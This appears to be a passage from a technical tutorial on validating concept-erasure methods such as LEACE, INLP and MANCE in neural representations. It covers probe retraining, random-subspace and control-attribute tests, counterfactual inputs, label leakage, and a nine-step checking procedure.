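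The edit still lowered the R² for redshift at the end of the model by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The probes read an average over all parts of the input, so differences between parts of the image may have preserved the information that the next block made readable again.

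## How can one check that the erased concept is the intended one?

The usual check is to train a new linear probe to predict the label from the edited representations. After LEACE, the probe will fail, at least on the fitting data, whatever the labels mean, so its failure doesn't establish that the erased concept is the intended one. Checking that requires evidence other than the labels used to fit the eraser.

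The probe is still worth training, because some edits fail even this test. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined a common shortcut, in which researchers project out the direction of a single probe and treat any change in the model's behavior as the effect of losing the concept. Jiang trained small networks on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After the projection, a newly trained probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases. As with gender in the biographies, the rest of the representation contained the same information, so researchers can't use such an edit to tell whether the model needs the concept.

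### Random subspaces

Almost any edit makes a language model somewhat worse, so a loss of performance doesn't show that the removed directions were special. The standard control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

The size of the erased subspace matters because removing a large one is a drastic edit even if it is chosen at random. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360. A random subspace of 17 dimensions contains on average 2% of the variance, while one of 360 contains 47%. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part of speech. In *LEACE*, erasure at a single layer had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, while INLP did the most damage at layer 6.

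Belrose and colleagues then erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, because each edit changes the input to later layers. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL, unlike LEACE, does not whiten the data. The last row gives the loss of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
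|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had no effect on LLaMA 7B, so the directions that LEACE removed clearly matter to the model. But LEACE and SAL erased the same part-of-speech tags, and the resulting losses differ by 1.5 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech. The LEACE figures may be too high as well. After LEACE, Pythia 12B did worse than the predictor that ignores context, even though that predictor also has no information about the surrounding parts of speech. Presumably part of Pythia's loss arose because its later layers had not been trained on anything like the edited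 representations.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the same control for three grammatical properties in BERT. Each cell gives two word-prediction accuracies, the first after erasing the property and the second after removing the same number of random directions. The unedited model scored 94%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 9%, 5% | 79%, 94% | 87%, 94% |
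| Part of speech, 45 tags | 15%, 5% | 65%, 94% | 71%, 94% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73%, 90% | 87%, 94% | 90%, 94% |

In the first two rows, random removal did more damage than INLP. INLP had removed about as many directions as BERT has dimensions, so the random control left almost nothing of the representation. Jiang found the same problem in a layer with 128 dimensions. Removing 100 random directions eliminated 59% of one network's accuracy above chance, while removing 32 eliminated only 4%. The control is informative only when removing that many random directions does almost no damage.

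Comparing the eraser with the removal of a random subspace can't identify which concept was erased. A random subspace contains little information about any particular concept, so an eraser that removed profession instead of gender would pass easily. A more demanding test compares the eraser with one of the same rank fitted to the suspected correlate. If erasing "gender" and erasing profession change the model's behavior in the same way, the gender labels probably picked out profession.

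Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model, as Elazar and colleagues had done. If the eraser removed only the labeled property, this should restore performance. After LEACE or mean projection, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties, compared with 87%, 92% and 97% after INLP. Since 97% is above the original 94%, part of the recovery probably comes from training the layer that receives the labels. Giving back shuffled labels would measure that part.

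### Control attributes

If an eraser removed something besides the intended concept, that other property should become harder to predict. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested this on the 40 labeled attributes of the CelebA photographs. For each attribute they erased, they chose as controls the five other attributes most correlated with it and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated are lipstick (absolute correlation about 0.8), heavy makeup, the absence of a beard, attractiveness and stubble. The least correlated are narrow eyes, blurriness, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin, all below 0.05.

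A drop in performance on the uncorrelated controls suggests general damage, while a drop on only the correlated controls suggests that erasure also removed the target's correlates.

MANCE is a nonlinear eraser that repeatedly trains a probe for the concept and shifts each representation to make the probe fail, but only in directions along which similar unedited representations vary. For 39 of the 40 attributes, at least one edit by its strongest version lowered accuracy on the uncorrelated controls by no more than one percentage point on average. With the correlated controls, this was true for only 19 attributes, and for 15 of those the edit reduced a nonlinear probe for the target to chance. When the researchers allowed a loss of three points, the counts were 40 and 34. Someone who tested only uncorrelated controls would therefore greatly overestimate the eraser's precision. One point is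 also a tight limit for 300 test photographs, especially since the researchers chose each method's best edit using those same photographs.

Erasing the intended concept can lower accuracy on a correlated control. The lipstick classifier, for example, may have been partly detecting women, in which case it should get worse. Testing it separately among women and among men, like the audits that He and colleagues ran within each diagnosis, helps show whether the loss is a fault. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a control is intact, either. In the example of nurses and surgeons, a retrained classifier could still separate the professions perfectly after LEACE had mixed gender into the profession coordinate. The researchers also acknowledge that the test covers only the controls that someone thought to label.

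In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned the two requirements into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit removes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes a probe's output for another property. Their target was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and the control was the number of a different noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They trained the probes for both properties on separate data in which the two were unrelated, so that neither probe could predict its property from the other.

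For a two-valued concept, the completeness of an erasure is the average of

1 − 2|p − ½|,

where p is the probability that the probe assigns to "singular" after the edit. At its best setting in BERT's last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. On average, the probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83%.

A low completeness score doesn't show that the information survived, because the formula ignores whether the probe is right and counts a confident wrong answer as incomplete erasure. Canby and colleagues also point out that their probes were trained only on unedited representations and may not work on erased ones. They found a much higher completeness, 1.00, for a method that uses INLP's classifiers to switch singular to plural instead of deleting the distinction, possibly because switched representations look more like those of real sentences.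 A probe retrained on the erased representations avoids this problem and better measures what is left.

### Changing the concept in the input

A more direct test is to change the concept in the input, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's outputs. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. When the prompt included realistic details such as a description of the company's culture, the models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, by up to 12 percentage points.

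Karvonen and Marks then edited the models whose weights are public. They computed a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of short machine-written scenarios. As a model processed a résumé, they moved every representation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. Because the directions were not computed from the résumés, this result is better evidence that they represent race and gender than a test on the fitting data.

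An edit that broke the model would also close the gaps, so Karvonen and Marks tested the edited models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. One can check whether an edit also removed relevant information by changing a qualification instead of a name. The edited model should respond to that change as strongly as the original model did. Counting how many individual decisions flip also helps, since equal average rates can hide changes in opposite directions.

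It's hard to change only one thing in a text. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) notes that changing the grammatical gender of a single noun may leave the sentence ungrammatical, so its method also changes the words that depend on the noun. Otherwise, the model might be responding to the bad grammar.

The comparison should use the model's final output, because an edit can remove a concept at one point in the model and leave it elsewhere. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that probes at later layers can often detect a property that INLP removed from an earlier one. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found something similar in image classifiers. They compared pictures with and without a misleading cue, such as an object that often appears next to a certain kind of car. One layer at a time, they replaced the representation at the cue's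 location with the one from the picture without the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the decision in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue had also changed the representation of other parts of the picture, which a probe at the edited location would miss.

### Labels from another source

If the labels were only a proxy for the concept, the eraser may have removed the proxy and left some of the concept. A second set of labels, obtained in a different way, can reveal this. In the earlier example of name lookups, what remained after erasure still had a correlation of 0.29 with true gender. With 100 people who state their own gender, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.29 would be detectable if one already knew which direction to test. Searching for that direction among 768 coordinates takes far more people.

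Karvonen and Marks used colleges as a second cue to race. They added membership in an alumni network to anonymized résumés, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or from Georgetown or Emory. The models' decisions depended on the college, and erasing the race direction found with the separate scenarios greatly reduced the difference. So the direction captures more than names associated with race. But colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, and erasing a direction that partly encoded prestige would have given a similar result.

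Human readers can also help check what was erased. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) trained a model to turn representations of biographies back into text, applied it to edited representations, and asked people to judge the gender of the person described. Readers judged 85% of the original biographies of women to be about women and 11% to be about men. After LEACE, they judged 26% to be about women, 66% to be about men, and 8% to be unclear. The text-generating model learned from ordinary biographies, which nearly always say "he" or "she", so it probably picks one when the representation no longer indicates gender. The shift is therefore not evidence that LEACE made the representations of women into representations of men.

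The generated texts are more useful for showing what else changed. When one edit moved the representations of men to where those of women are, a Florida lawyer who handled a variety of issues became a woman practicing family law, including child custody. The difference between the groups apparently included legal specialty, which a list of controls would probably not have covered. A single text proves little, since the model may have invented the specialty. Comparing many edited texts with texts generated from unedited representations would show which changes are systematic.

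### Edits that write the label back

Some edits add information about the label. This can happen when someone fits an eraser to a dataset and then publishes the edited version of the same dataset. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, gives a short proof for projecting out the difference between the class means. After the projection, both classes have the same mean c. Now leave out one example x from a class of n. The mean of the others in that class is

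c − (x − c)/(n − 1),

which lies slightly further from x than c does. The mean of the other class is still c, so x is closer to the wrong class. A classifier that picks the nearer mean gets every left-out example wrong, unless x happens to equal c. Anyone who knows the other labels can reverse its answer and get the right one.

In Johansson's experiments with INLP on reviews, the nearest neighbor of an edited example tended to have the opposite label, and cross-validated probes fell far below chance. Accuracy that low is therefore a warning sign, not evidence of especially thorough erasure. Johansson could often recover the original groups without labels by dividing the examples so that members of each group were as unlike each other as possible. This worked best when the representations had many more dimensions than there were examples. It worked even on random data unrelated to the labels,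 so the information must have come from the edit.

Fitting the eraser on separate data prevents this. Johansson's result is therefore a reason to be careful about fitting it on the same X-rays that a hospital will release, as He and colleagues did in one test. The danger is smaller when examples outnumber dimensions.

The risk is greater if the edit itself uses each example's label. Oracle LEACE, a variant by EleutherAI, turns x into

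x + (p − z)δ,

where z is the example's label (0 or 1), p is the share of examples with label 1, and δ is the difference between the class means. This guards the label with an even smaller change than ordinary LEACE, but it shifts the two classes by different amounts. Suppose half of the people are women, and a feature is 1 for 60% of the women and 50% of the men, and 0 for everyone else. Then δ is 0.1. The women's values become 0.95 and −0.05, and the men's become 1.05 and 0.05. Both groups now average 0.55, so the label is linearly guarded, but every single value reveals the person's gender.

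EleutherAI warns that the edit, which uses the labels, can increase the information about the concept available to nonlinear models. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE applies the same function to every new representation, whatever its label, so it can't add information about that label. The method that subtracted the average effect of a chest tube from every X-ray with a tube also used the labels, which may be another reason it made tubes easier to detect.

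Medical researchers often use a similar edit, which subtracts from each feature whatever a linear regression on an unwanted variable predicts. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case on bank customer data by treating the outcome itself as the unwanted variable. The edit barely changed the features, but it raised a small decision tree's AUROC for predicting the outcome from 0.75 to 0.98. When the researchers first shuffled the features, which destroyed any real information, the edit raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

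One way to test an eraser is to shuffle the representations among the examples, run the whole erasure, and train a nonlinear classifier on the result. Any accuracy clearly above chance must come from the edit. But the test can miss some leaks. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, the leak depended on how the feature was distributed within each group, and shuffling across groups hid it.

### A procedure for checking an eraser

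1. Write down the intended concept, the properties that should survive, and which inferences about the concept are acceptable.
2. Measure how strongly the labels correlate with those properties. Use both the most and the least correlated ones as controls. If a strong correlate has to survive, balance the data or erase within strata.
3. Put different people into the sets for fitting the eraser, training the probes and testing. Don't fit the eraser on data that you will publish.
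4. Choose an eraser that needs no labels for new examples. Fit it, then train new linear and nonlinear probes. Accuracy above chance means that the erasure is incomplete, and accuracy far below chance suggests that the sets overlap.
5. Compare the effect on the model with that of random subspaces of the same rank, and with that of erasers fitted to the suspected correlates.
6. Test the controls overall and within each group, with retrained classifiers and with a frozen one that never used the concept. Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score shows whether a classifier relies on the correlation.
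7. Test the edited representations on labels from a second source, even if only a few hundred people have them.
8. Change the concept in real inputs, then change a control, and compare the model's final outputs. Only the change in the control should still matter.
9. If the probes in step 4 find nothing but step 7 or 8 still detects the concept, first check for nonlinear information or a later layer that recovers it. Otherwise the labels probably missed part of the concept. If the controls suffer, the labels probably included a correlate. In both of these cases, fix the labels or the sample before trying a stronger eraser.
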